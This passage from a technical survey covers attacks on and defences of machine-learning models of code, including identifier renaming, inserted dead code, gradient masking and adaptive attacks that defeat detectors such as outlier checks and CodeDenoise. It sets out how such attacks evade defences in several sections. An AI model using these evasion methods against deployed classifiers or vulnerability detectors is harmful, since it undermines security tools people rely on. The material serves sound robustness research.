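    for (v2 = 2; v2 < v1; v2++)
        if (v1 % v2 == 0) v3 = 0;
    return v3;
}
```

Renaming `prime` to `maxindex` or `sushu` doesn't change the normaliser's output, because the output depends only on which places in the program share a name, and a valid rename never changes that. For renaming alone, the model's true robustness R therefore equals its clean accuracy, so the evaluator can estimate it without an attack. They only need to check that the normaliser works, for example by renaming some programs at random and comparing the outputs.

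The guarantee doesn't cover other edits. If an attacker adds the unused declaration `int spare;` at the top of the function, `spare` becomes `v2`, which shifts `i` to `v3` and `prime` to `v4`. The normaliser should therefore remove unused variables before it numbers the rest.

Removing dead code in general is harder. A tool can easily delete `if (0) prime = i + n;` because the condition is a constant, but it may miss this branch:

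```c
if (n * n % 4 == 2) prime = i + n;
```

A branch that runs only if a square number leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 4 is dead code, because the remainder is always 0 or 1. A tool that only looks for constant conditions would keep it. No tool can find all dead code, because it would have to decide whether any given routine finishes. Yefet and colleagues make the same point about defences that try to delete unreachable code. A careful normaliser removes only code it can prove is dead, which protects the model against the kinds of dead code it recognises.

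Normalisation also discards any useful information in the names. Yefet and colleagues measured this loss for the function-naming model code2vec by replacing every variable with a single "unknown" symbol. They tested only functions that the original model named correctly, so that model's F1 on them was 100.

| Version of code2vec | F1 on unmodified functions | Predictions that renaming failed to change |
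|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 6.0% |
| Variables hidden only when the model is in use | 79.98 | 100% |
| Variables hidden in training as well | 90.40 | 100% |

Retraining recovers about half of the loss because the model learns to use other evidence. The remaining loss of 9.6 points is probably a slight overestimate, since the functions were chosen because the original model got them right, and a new model can only do as well or worse on them. A retrained code2vec that kept the 100,000 most common names scored 98.99, so about one point of the loss may not come from hiding the names.

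Replacing every variable with the same symbol also removes more information than necessary, because it makes `n % i` and `i % n` identical. Numbered placeholders keep the two expressions distinct but still lose the meaning of names such as `array`, which matters more for some tasks than for others. *CARBON* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies in which replacing names with "VAR" clearly hurt function naming and code completion.

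### How much accuracy a guarantee costs

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) analyse the theoretical trade-off in normalisation in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*. They treat each program as a point and draw an arrow from x to z if one allowed edit turns x into z. Two programs are in the same group if a chain of arrows connects them, whatever the direction of each arrow. A classifier is robust throughout a group if and only if it gives every program in the group the same label. The normaliser can guarantee this by picking one member of each group as the standard form and converting the rest of the group to it.

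Let μ(x) be the probability that program x turns up, and P(l | x) the probability that its correct label is l. The best possible accuracy with normalisation is

Σ over groups C of [max over labels l of Σ μ(x) · P(l | x), for all x in C].

A classifier is most accurate when it gives each group its most common label. Allowing another kind of edit can merge two groups, so it can lower this maximum accuracy but never raise it.

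Suppose two programmers write the same short program, except that A always uses a `for` loop and B always uses a `while` loop. A classifier that uses this difference can identify the author every time. If a normaliser first converts every `for` loop to a `while` loop, the two versions become identical. If A wrote 60% of the programs, the best possible accuracy then falls from 100% to 60%. An attacker who can convert either kind of loop to the other would reduce the accuracy of the classifier without normalisation to zero, but couldn't affect the one with normalisation.

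When an attacker can undo every edit using other allowed edits, the best classifier that normalises its inputs is as accurate under attack as any classifier could be. This may not hold if the attacker can add code but not delete it. Wang and colleagues give an example in which program x can become z₁ or z₂, but neither can change back. If the three programs have different labels and make up 2%, 49% and 49% of inputs, a classifier that normalises is right on at most 49% of inputs. A classifier that labels z₁ and z₂ correctly without normalising is right on 98%, even under attack.

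Finding the exact standard form could require listing every program in a group, so Wang and colleagues use a faster approximation, FastNorm. It counts 16 features of a program, such as the number of `for` loops and C-style output calls, and applies edits that lower the total until no such edit remains. Each edit lowers the total by at least one, so a program with a starting total of 30 needs at most 30 edits.

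Nobody runs the normalised program, so the normaliser doesn't have to preserve its behaviour. FastNorm replaces the smaller integer types with `long long`, although this can change what happens when a number becomes too large for its type. That does little harm in authorship attribution, but in defect prediction it could remove the bug that the model is supposed to find.

Wang and colleagues tested FastNorm on 1,632 C++ files by 204 authors, who all solved the same eight Google Code Jam problems. They trained the models on seven problems and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until each problem had been the test once. The attacker could use 42 kinds of edit, and FastNorm undid 35 of them. It did not change variable and function names because an attacker can copy another author's naming habits, and because removing names could hide too much evidence of who wrote the code.

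| Accuracy | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, adversarial training | LSTM, normalised | Random forest, ordinary | Random forest, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 90.4% | 76.1% |
| Attack with the 35 edits FastNorm undoes | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% | 13.2% | 72.3% |
| Attack with all 42 edits | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% | 0.8% | 70.2% |
| Attack with only the other 7 edits, starting from the normalised program | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% | 10.2% | 37.3% |

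A perfect normaliser would make the first two rows equal for the normalised models. The LSTM lost 5.0 points, which shows that FastNorm sometimes leaves equivalent programs in different forms.

The normalised LSTM's measured robustness was 71.5% against all 42 edits but 49.9% against the last seven. Because the 42 edits include those seven, the LSTM's true robustness to all 42 is at most 49.9%, and the 71.5% is too optimistic. The attack using all 42 probably used much of its search on edits that FastNorm then undid.

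Normalisation lowers the LSTM's clean accuracy by 9.7 points but raises its accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 0.9% to 49.9%. It therefore gives more correct answers overall if attackers supply more than about one in six inputs (9.7 / (9.7 + 49.0)).

Normalising the whole dataset took less than 12 hours. Adversarial training took more than 20 days, even though Wang and colleagues had to weaken the attack used in training to finish in that time. The adversarially trained LSTM reached about 60% against the weakened attack but only 25.1% against the full one. Adversarial training might give better results with more computing power, so normalisation's advantage in this comparison is mainly that it needs less computation. Normalisation also works for random forests, which don't fit the usual adversarial training loop because they don't learn by gradual updates.

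Developers can combine the two. Wang and colleagues propose normalising the edits that can be undone and using adversarial training for the rest:

min over f of Σ [max over allowed edits A of L(f, A(N(xᵢ)), yᵢ)].

For example, if the normaliser standardises names, the attacker no longer has to try thousands of names for each variable and can concentrate on dead code.

### Training a model to represent equivalent programs alike

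Contrastive pre-training keeps the names in the input but trains the network to give a program and its edited version similar representations. For each program x, the developer produces an equivalent version x⁺ and compares both with unrelated programs x₁, x₂ and so on. If s is the similarity between two representations, a common loss is

−log [exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, xⱼ)/τ))],

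where τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

Suppose τ = 0.1, the edited version has a similarity of 0.9, and a single unrelated program has a similarity of 0.8. The edited version's share is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the unrelated program's similarity to 0.4, the share rises to over 99% and the loss falls below 0.01. The unrelated programs are necessary because a network could otherwise give every program the same representation, which would be perfectly robust to edits but useless for telling programs apart.

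The "unrelated" programs are usually the other programs in the training batch, and some of them may be related. In a random batch of 64 OJ programs, a given program has a 46% chance of solving the same problem as at least one of the other 63. When this happens, the loss pushes apart programs that a classifier should later treat alike.

ContraBERT applies contrastive learning to pre-trained models of code, starting from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Its advantage over adversarial training is that one round of pre-training can serve many tasks, since whether two programs are equivalent doesn't depend on the task. The edits used to create equivalent programs also require no labels.

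But similar representations don't guarantee the same answer. Suppose the correct label leads by 2 points, and moving the representation by a distance d changes the lead by at most 10d. An edit can't flip the answer unless it moves the representation by more than 0.2. Contrastive training keeps this movement small for the edits in its training data, but an attacker looks for the edit that moves the representation most. Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit, because if most programs that contain `sushu` are about prime numbers, the ordinary loss still rewards the model for relying on the word.

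Models that write code can't simply ignore an edit, because if the prompt contains a new variable name, the answer has to use it. SemRep, from March 2026, trains a generative model on the transformations themselves.

### Subtracting the influence of names

Gao and colleagues try to keep the useful information in names while removing their misleading influence. In one of their examples, a model correctly predicts the name "sort" for a Java function, but renaming the array from `arr` to `f` changes the prediction to "open". Many functions named "open" in the training data use `f` for a file, so the model has learned to associate `f` with "open".

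In causal terms, names affect the prediction along two paths. They can suggest an answer by themselves, as `f` suggests "open", or they can help the model interpret the rest of the code. CARBON is designed to block the first path and keep the second. It runs the same network on the program without the names, on the names alone, and on the complete program, which gives three sets of scores, Z_F, Z_T and Z_K. In training, after an initial period on the complete program, the model's answer comes from the average of the three. The training loss also includes the losses for the two partial versions, so the network learns to predict from names alone.

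When the model is in use, the names-only scores get less weight:

Z = Z_F + Z_K + (1 − α)Z_T.

If α is 0, the formula ranks the labels in the same order as the average does, and if α is 1, the names-only scores have no effect. Here is an invented example for the sorting function after the rename.

| Scores | "sort" | "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Without names | 3 | 1 |
| Complete program | 2 | 3 |
| Names only | 0 | 3 |
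| Total with α = 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Total with α = 1 | 5 | 4 |

Removing the names-only scores corrects the answer, but the complete program still contains the names. If the attacker found a name that raised the complete program's score for "open" from 3 to 6, the total would be 7 and the answer would be wrong again. CARBON therefore can't give the guarantee that normalisation does.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on the original data and on a copy in which they had replaced every identifier with a random one from the dataset.

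| Task and model | Improvement on original code | Improvement on renamed code |
|---|---|---|
| Function naming, NCS (F1) | 0.5% | 37.9% |
| Defect detection, CodeBERT (accuracy) | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Code classification, CodeBERT (accuracy) | 0.3% | 1.9% |

The small gains on original code are encouraging, since many other defences lose accuracy there. But random renames are a weak test, because a guided search can change far more of the models' predictions. The improvements show that the models cope better with unfamiliar names, but not how well they would resist an attacker who searches for the most damaging names. CARBON also runs the network three times for each prediction and has no specific defence against dead code.

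### Checking for names that don't belong

A developer may be unable to retrain a model that is already in use, so Yefet and colleagues tested a check that runs before code2vec and looks for a variable name that doesn't fit its surroundings. For each variable, the check measures the distance between the variable's vector and the average vector of all the other names and constants in the function. It replaces the most distant variable with the "unknown" symbol if that distance exceeds a threshold σ.

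If a function has one variable and three other symbols, whose vectors are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), the average of those three vectors is (1, 1). Yefet and colleagues used σ = 2.7.

| Vector of the variable | Distance from (1, 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5), a strange name chosen by an attacker | 5.0 | Hidden |
| (3, 3), an unusual but honest name | 2.8 | Hidden |
| (2, 3), a misleading name that fits the code | 2.2 | Kept |

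The second and third rows show the two ways the check can fail. Changing σ reduces one kind of failure but increases the other, since a lower threshold hides more adversarial names but also more non-adversarial ones.

With σ = 2.7, the share of predictions that withstood renaming rose from 6.0% to 74.35%, and the share that withstood an inserted unused variable rose from 22.83% to 96.73%. F1 on unmodified functions fell from 100 to 97.92. Adversarial training did slightly worse against renaming (68.80%), slightly better against inserted variables (99.33%), and had a lower F1 of 94.98.

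The protection depended heavily on which function name the attacker wanted the model to predict. The share that withstood renaming rose from 10.39% to 99.98% for "mergeFrom", but only from 55.65% to 60.27% for "load". One possible reason is that names that suggest "load" also fit naturally into many other functions.

The test also suits the defence unusually well, because the attack changed or added only one variable and the check hides only one. If an attacker renamed two variables, one misleading name would remain. Yefet and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the model but not the check.

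### False alarms on honest code

The false-alarm rate may be much higher than the fall in F1 of about two points, because the model often gives the right answer even when the check hides a name that no attacker changed. An evaluator should measure the rate directly by counting how many unmodified programs the check changes.

The consequences of rejecting suspect inputs depend on how common attacks are. Suppose a check catches 90% of adversarial programs but also flags 5% of benign ones, and that 10 of every 1,000 inputs come from an attacker.

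| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 10 | 9 |
| Honest | 990 | about 50 |

Only about 15% of the flagged programs are adversarial. False alarms do little harm if the system only hides one name in each flagged program. They do more harm if it rejects those programs or sends them to a security analyst, who would then spend most of their time on programs that aren't adversarial.

False alarms also affect some programmers more than others. People who name variables in a language other than English, or who work in a specialised field, are more likely to use words that are rare in the training data. Minified code may contain hardly any ordinary names. The evaluator should therefore report the false-alarm rate separately for such groups, using code that the check's developers didn't use to choose the threshold.

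### Repairing the input

A system can replace a suspicious name with a better one instead of hiding it. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) introduced CodeDenoise, which does this without changing the model. In the paper's example, a fine-tuned CodeBERT labels a bubble sort as a selection sort because a variable is named `a1_selection`. CodeDenoise renames the variable to `count`, and the model gives the right answer. Tian and colleagues also tried 20 random names, and none corrected the mistake.

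CodeDenoise works in three stages.

1. It makes several copies of the program, by default as many as the program has identifiers, and renames one random identifier in each. If the most common answer for the copies differs from the model's original answer, CodeDenoise treats the original answer as suspect.
2. It ranks the identifiers in a suspect program by the model's attention weights, which measure how much the network draws on each token.
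3. It hides the highest-ranked identifier and asks a second model for a replacement. If the new name changes the answer, CodeDenoise stops and returns the new answer. If the name only lowers the model's confidence in the old answer, CodeDenoise keeps it and goes on to the next identifier. Otherwise, it undoes the change.

The second model is a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned only on training programs that the main model classifies correctly. This makes it more likely to suggest names that lead to correct answers, not just names that look natural.

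The last stage is almost the same as a renaming attack, because it searches for a name that flips the model's answer. Flipping the answer helps only if it was wrong, so the first stage is essential. On defect prediction, Tian and colleagues also tried repairing every program without checking whether the answer was suspect. The counts below are for 1,000 programs and use the average results of three models, which start with an accuracy of about 84%.

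| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | about 34 | about 2 |
| Without the check | about 66 | about 112 |

Without the check, CodeDenoise would correct more mistakes but make the models less accurate overall.

Across 18 models and datasets, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91% of wrong answers and made 0.09% of right ones wrong, taking an average of 0.48 seconds per input. Its check flags more inputs if it renames up to five identifiers in each copy instead of one. With that setting, CodeDenoise corrected 26.08% of wrong answers, but it also made 0.29% of right ones wrong and took 1.70 seconds per input. Using the most common answer among the copies corrected only 1.47% of wrong answers on defect prediction, so most of the benefit comes from choosing the new name carefully.

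These results are for ordinary mistakes. CodeDenoise was also tested on a small set of adversarial examples from ALERT, which attacks models using natural-looking names. It flagged 90.59% of the examples and repaired 56.17%, or about 51% of the total if the repair rate counts only flagged examples. This is promising for a method that needs no retraining, but the test covered only defect prediction, and the examples were made to fool the models without CodeDenoise.

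The high detection rate probably depends on ALERT stopping as soon as the answer flips, which tends to leave the model nearly undecided. In that state, many different renames change the answer, and the check succeeds. If a program has ten identifiers and only one of them causes the mistake, most copies still contain the harmful name, so the most common answer would almost always stay wrong. An attack that continued until the model was confident in the wrong answer might be harder to detect.

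CodeDenoise also needs the model's attention weights, which many online services don't provide. It only repairs names, and Tian and colleagues leave structural changes, such as rewritten loops, for future work.

### Letting the model decline to answer

To make type inference more robust, Bielik and Vechev let the model abstain from predicting, give it only the parts of the program that matter for a prediction, and train it adversarially on those parts.

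The model calculates a certainty score g(x) and answers only if g(x) is at least a threshold h. A developer who raises h gets fewer answers but also fewer mistakes. Learning when to abstain is easier than learning the right answer for every sample, and it avoids distorting the network's other predictions to fit the most difficult cases.

The second change reduces the number of places where an edit can affect the answer. Bielik and Vechev turn the program into a graph based on its syntax tree, with extra connections between uses of the same variable. A graph neural network passes information along these connections, so removing one can stop one part of the program from influencing another. Bielik and Vechev remove connections in four steps.

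1. They train a model and use its gradients to measure how much each part of the program matters for each prediction.
2. An optimisation program looks for the smallest set of connection types that still links the important parts to the place where the model makes its prediction.
3. They delete all other connections and train the model on adversarial examples using the smaller graph.
4. They repeat the process until the graph stops shrinking.

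For example, if no path remains from the variable `hex` to the prediction for `parseInt`, renaming `hex` can't change that prediction. This resembles normalisation, but the method learns what to discard and can discard different things for different predictions. The rule for deleting a connection uses only the kinds of syntax involved, such as "identifier" or "function call", because if it used names, an attacker could influence which connections survive by renaming something.

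A single model makes predictions for only 17% to 20% of samples at the strictest setting, so Bielik and Vechev write its predictions into the program and train another model on the remaining samples. Once the first model has predicted that `parseInt` returns a number, the next can infer that `v` in `v = parseInt(...)` is a number too. With seven or eight models, the system makes predictions for about 30% of samples.

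They then add a final model that makes a prediction whenever the others abstain. The following results are for systems that never abstain, so a sample counts as robust only if the model gets it right under all the tested edits.

| Training | GGNN accuracy | GGNN robustness | GNT accuracy | GNT robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 52.1% | 89.3% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial only | 86.1% | 57.9% | 88.3% | 50.0% |
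| Complete method | 87.7% | 67.0% | 86.6% | 62.3% |

For GGNN, the complete method improved robustness by 14.9 points and accuracy slightly. Adversarial training alone improved robustness by 5.8 points, so most of the gain came from the other changes. GNT's robustness also rose by 14.9 points, but its accuracy fell by 2.7 points. For both models, an attacker could still cause mistakes on about a third of the samples.

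At the strictest setting, GNT answers 29.3% of samples, with about 99.9% accuracy and robustness on them. But abstentions count as robust, and an attacker can make GNT abstain on 10% of these samples. For GGNN, the share is about 24%. An attacker who only wants to disable a tool therefore has a much easier task than one would expect from the 99.9%.

The trade-off is easier to see in numbers of samples. These are GGNN's results for every 1,000 samples under attack.

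| | Always answers | Answers only when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Right under every tested edit | 670 | 231 |
| Wrong, or an edit can make it wrong | 330 | 10 |
| Abstains, or an edit can make it abstain | 0 | 759 |

The cautious system gives up 439 right answers to avoid 320 wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the cautious system scores higher when 320c > 439, or c is above about 1.4. On unmodified programs, the threshold is about 4.7, because the system that always answers makes far fewer mistakes there. A type inference tool that programmers use as a convenience may therefore do better by always answering. If another program relies on the types without checking them, a wrong type could easily do more than five times as much harm as a right one does good, which would make the cautious system better.

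A model that can abstain can still make confident mistakes on unmodified programs. Bielik and Vechev traced the remaining errors on such programs to code structures that were missing from the training data and that none of their edits produced. Developers should therefore test the certainty score on unusual code rather than assume that the model will abstain on it.

### Choosing between the methods

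The choice depends first on whether the developer can retrain the model, and then on whether the task needs the names.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | A normaliser for the language, and usually retraining | Useful names and style; 10 to 14 points of accuracy in authorship attribution | Edits that the normaliser doesn't undo |
| Contrastive pre-training | A large set of programs and edited versions | Another round of pre-training | Edits missing from the training data; fine-tuning may bring back a reliance on names |
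| Subtracting the influence of names | Retraining, and a way to separate names from other tokens | Three runs of the network per prediction | Misleading names in the complete program; dead code |
| Outlier check | Vectors for the names | About 2 points of F1, and false alarms on unusual names | Misleading names that fit the code; several renames at once |
| Input denoising | Attention weights, probabilities and a second model | About half a second per input | Changes to structure; attacks that leave the model confident |
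| Abstention with a pruned graph and adversarial training | A graph-based model and repeated retraining | About 70% of answers at the strictest setting | Edits that make the model abstain |

For a classifier of OJ programs, replacing identifiers with numbered placeholders is a sensible first step, because the label depends on what the program computes and the replacement is a simple way to ensure that renaming cannot change the prediction. The developer can then use adversarial training against dead code and other edits. A model that suggests function names would lose too much useful information if identifiers were replaced, so contrastive pre-training or CARBON is a better starting point.

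Some combinations don't make sense. Once a normaliser has replaced every name with a placeholder, an outlier check has no unusual names to find, and CodeDenoise has nothing useful to rename. Abstention works with any of the training methods. It is most useful when a person or a slower tool can take over the programs the model declines. An attacker who can't force a wrong answer may still try to send that person more work than they can handle.

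## Re-testing a hardened model

An attack may fail more often after hardening because the model is more robust, or only because the attack has become worse at finding adversarial examples that still exist. A re-test has to distinguish these causes. It can go wrong if the evaluator reuses adversarial examples found before hardening, relies on gradients that no longer help, designs the attack without considering the defence, or tests only the kind of edit used in training.

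### Reusing old adversarial examples

Yang and colleagues reported high scores for their hardened CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on adversarial examples that ALERT had found against the original models. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* also scores hardened models on a set of examples prepared in advance.

A hardened model's score depends on which old examples the evaluator uses. Yang and colleagues also tested their hardened models on examples from a version of MHM that picks from the same natural-looking names as ALERT but searches differently. CodeBERT scored 67.89% and GraphCodeBERT 75.93% on these, compared with around 90% for both on ALERT's examples. A search aimed at the hardened models could lower their scores more than either set did.

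*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), which studied models that do not process programs, measured how much accuracy a hardened model can lose under new attacks. It trained one logistic regression on clean data plus attacked copies prepared in advance against an ordinary model, and another on attacks that it regenerated throughout training. It then tested both on new attacks. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

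| | Trained on fixed examples | Trained on renewed examples |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.6% | 74.0% |
| Strongest new attack | 29.6% | 71.9% |

The evaluator should start again from the unmodified test programs and search against the hardened model, using at least as many model calls as before hardening. An equal budget may still be too small. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defence isn't more robust just because each attack takes ten seconds instead of one. If hardening only doubles the number of calls an attack needs, the apparent gain disappears when the evaluator doubles the budget.

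### When gradients stop helping

A defence can leave adversarial examples in place but remove the gradients that lead an attacker to them. This is known as gradient masking.

If a classifier with two labels scores the correct label one point above the other, the correct label has a probability p of 0.73, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is p − 1 = −0.27. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the model's answer for any program, so its true robustness R stays the same. But the correct label now leads by 100 points, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. The gradient becomes 0, so CARROT's formula gives every candidate name the same score. MHM can't make progress either, because most renames leave the rounded p unchanged. The estimated robustness R̃ would therefore rise even though the model hadn't improved.

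Random renaming would work as well as before, because it needs only the labels. The evaluator can also fix the other two attacks by making them reduce the margin between the scores instead of p.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image-classifier defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that didn't help the attacker, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the seven replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which blocks gradients. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under a gradient attack. Yet adversarial examples made on a different model lowered its accuracy to 67%, a sign that the gradient attack wasn't working properly. When Athalye and colleagues calculated gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding, accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial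 training without the encoding.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke a defence in which each layer of the network keeps its largest outputs and sets the rest to 0. Slight changes to the image change which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss nearby. The defence's developers had claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

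For images, black-box attacks that beat gradient attacks are a warning sign of gradient masking. This comparison is less conclusive for code, because gradient-guided renaming can lose to MHM even on an unhardened model, as it did on OJClone. The evaluator should therefore run hill climbing with gradient-chosen names and with random names, both before and after hardening. If the gradients helped against the original model but not the hardened one, masking is a likely cause.

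A few other checks are easy to run. Random renaming shouldn't find many adversarial examples that the guided search misses, and allowing more edits should never lower the success rate. But one of Athalye and colleagues' signs doesn't apply to code. They expect every attack on images to succeed when it can make unlimited changes, since it could replace the whole image. Edits to code must preserve behaviour however many there are, and a classifier with a perfect name normaliser can withstand any number of renames.

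### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences they studied, although the developers of nearly all of them had already tried their own adaptive attacks. They conclude that designing such attacks cannot be automated, because each attack has to fit its defence.

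One of the 13 defences resembles a defence for code. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores shift too much. This catches ordinary attacks, which tend to stop just past the decision boundary or to make the model abnormally confident. Its developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the defence detected at most 17% of the results. When the search also accounted for the noise, detection fell to 0%, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time.

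CodeDenoise uses random renames in much the same way, but its test used ALERT examples that were generated without accounting for the check. The table suggests ways to adapt a search to this and other defences for code.

| Defence | Adapted attack |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Use only edits that the normaliser doesn't undo, and measure p on the normalised program |
| Outlier check on names | Consider only names that pass the check, and rename several variables |
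| Input denoising | Lower the average p over many randomly renamed copies, so that the wrong answer survives the vote |
| Abstention | Look for wrong answers with a certainty score above the threshold, and separately for edits that make the model abstain |

In the authorship experiments, concentrating the attack on the edits that FastNorm doesn't undo lowered the normalised LSTM's accuracy by a further 21.6 points.

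### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Earlier studies often used different attack methods for training and testing, but both methods made the same kind of edit. For example, Yang and colleagues trained on ALERT's renames and tested on MHM's. In the CARROT study, training on renaming gave little protection against dead code, but that result covers only one model and one pair of edits.

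Risse and Böhme (2023) studied the question systematically in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. They fine-tuned six pre-trained transformers, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, to detect vulnerable functions. The datasets were Devign (26,400 C functions) and VulDeePecker (61,600 C and C++ samples). Their 11 transformations included renaming or reordering parameters, inserting code that never runs, moving the function's body into a second function, and adding comments. The eleventh applied one of the other ten, chosen at random, to each function.

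For each transformation t, the experiment had four steps.

1. Train a model on unmodified functions and measure its score on unmodified test functions.
2. Apply t to the test functions and measure the same model again.
3. Apply t to the training functions, train a new model, and test it on functions edited with t.
4. Test the new model on functions edited with each of the other transformations.

The table gives the average change from the score in step 1, which was 65.7% accuracy on Devign and an F1 of about 87% on VulDeePecker.

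| Training functions | Test functions | Accuracy on Devign, in points | F1 on VulDeePecker, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Edited | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Edited | Edited in the same way | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Edited | Edited in a different way | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same kind of edit used in the test recovered 69.0% of the lost performance on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different kind increased the loss by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker.

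The 77.5% figure overstates the harm because it averages the models' ratios. The average loss on VulDeePecker grew by 37%, from 4.3 to 5.9 points. CoTexT raises the reported figure because its loss more than tripled, though only from 0.6 to 2.0 points. For GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, the loss on VulDeePecker was slightly smaller after training on a different edit, while all six models did worse on Devign. The results are strong evidence that training on one kind of edit doesn't generally protect against another, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

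The training method may also explain some of the extra loss. Risse and Böhme's algorithm replaces every training function with its edited version, so the new models never train on unmodified code, whereas CARROT keeps the original programs and adds edited ones.

Variety in the training edits seems to help. When Risse and Böhme trained on a random mixture of transformations that excluded the one used for testing, the models recovered part of their lost performance. But some transformations in the mixture were closely related to the excluded one, since several of them add comments. The Tigress transformations in the ZigZag experiments may have overlapped similarly. An evaluator should therefore hold out a whole family of edits, not just one member.

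These tests used fixed or random edits without a search, so they don't measure accuracy under attack. Even so, adding an empty function and a call to it lowered one model's accuracy by 18.1 points. All the experiments took about 60 days on a single A100 GPU. A developer who can't rotate every transformation can reserve one family and use tools to generate new transformations.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find similar weaknesses in newer models, although there appears to be no full repeat of this design on current large language models. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) rewrote conditions and loops in 23,144 functions, one place at a time, to produce 48,182 variants, and most of the models performed worse on them. *ConceptCoder* (2026) used a harder test, with variable names and dead API calls that had appeared only in the opposite class of the training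 data. Its training method, which teaches models concepts related to vulnerabilities, outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, but the paper counts an F1 above 30 as high on this test.

A single measure can hide a drop in performance. In *LLMxCPG* (2025), edits to functions from PrimeVul, a vulnerability dataset, caused a detector to flag more functions as vulnerable, which raised its recall but lowered its precision. An evaluator who counted only missed vulnerabilities would have concluded that the edits improved the detector.

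### Edits that should change the answer

A model can also become too stable. Compare two loops that fill an array `a` with n elements.

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i <= n; i++) a[i] = 0;
```

The second loop writes past the end of the array, a common vulnerability. Suppose a developer trains a detector to give the same answer for `i < n`, `n > i` and `!(i >= n)`. The detector could learn that the three conditions are equivalent, or it could learn to ignore comparison operators. Either would make it robust to these rewrites, but a detector that ignores the operators would miss the bug. Similarly, a detector that learns to ignore inserted `if` branches may also ignore the safety check that a patch adds.

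This failure is called over-invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that the content that determines an image's class can be changed without changing the network's internal activations. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that hardening can make the problem worse. After small changes to images, human labellers assigned them a new class, while the predictions of models with certified robustness provably stayed the same.

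The conflict is less direct for code than for images. The images within a fixed distance of an input can include some from another class, in which case a model that gives them all the same label will misclassify some. Valid edits to code keep the correct label, so they never require over-invariance. Over-invariance can still arise if the model learns too broad a rule, or if a faulty transformation trains it to treat two different programs as equivalent.

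Pairs of similar programs with different labels test for it. Let a be the share of pairs in which the model labels both programs correctly, and b the share in which it gets both wrong. In the other pairs, it gives the same answer twice and is right once. Its accuracy is therefore

a + (1 − a − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

A detector that ignores every patch scores exactly 50%, however well it does on ordinary test data.

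Risse and Böhme built such a test, VulnPatchPairs, by combining the vulnerable functions in Devign with their patched versions. It contains 26,200 functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU. The table shows the average accuracy of the six models.

| Training data | Tested on Devign | Tested on VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

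Training on the pairs helped a little, but the resulting models were only barely more accurate than labeling every Devign function safe, which would be right about 54% of the time.

Over-invariance alone would give 50%, so it can't explain the 43.4%. By the formula, the share of pairs in which the models got both programs wrong was 13 percentage points higher than the share in which they got both right. CodeBERT's accuracy of 29.4% means it reversed the labels in at least 41% of the pairs. Something about the patched versions must have pushed the models towards the wrong answer. One possible cause is formatting, since the vulnerable functions came from an existing dataset and the patched ones from the projects' repositories, but Risse and Böhme don't establish this.

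Wrong labels explain less of the low score. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" and found that 68 were vulnerable, 23 were not, and 9 remained undecided. If a function labelled vulnerable was already safe, a perfect detector would call both versions safe and be marked wrong on one of them. If 23% of pairs were like this, it would score about 88%, still far above 43.4%.

Missing context is a more serious limit. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found that for more than 90% of functions in the most popular datasets, nobody can tell from the function alone whether it makes the program vulnerable. In one example, a function divides by `num_splits` and crashes if it is 0. If every caller already rules out 0, a detector could be right to call the unpatched function safe. Evaluators can include the callers in the input, or check whether the model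 at least rates the unpatched version as more likely to be vulnerable than the patched one.

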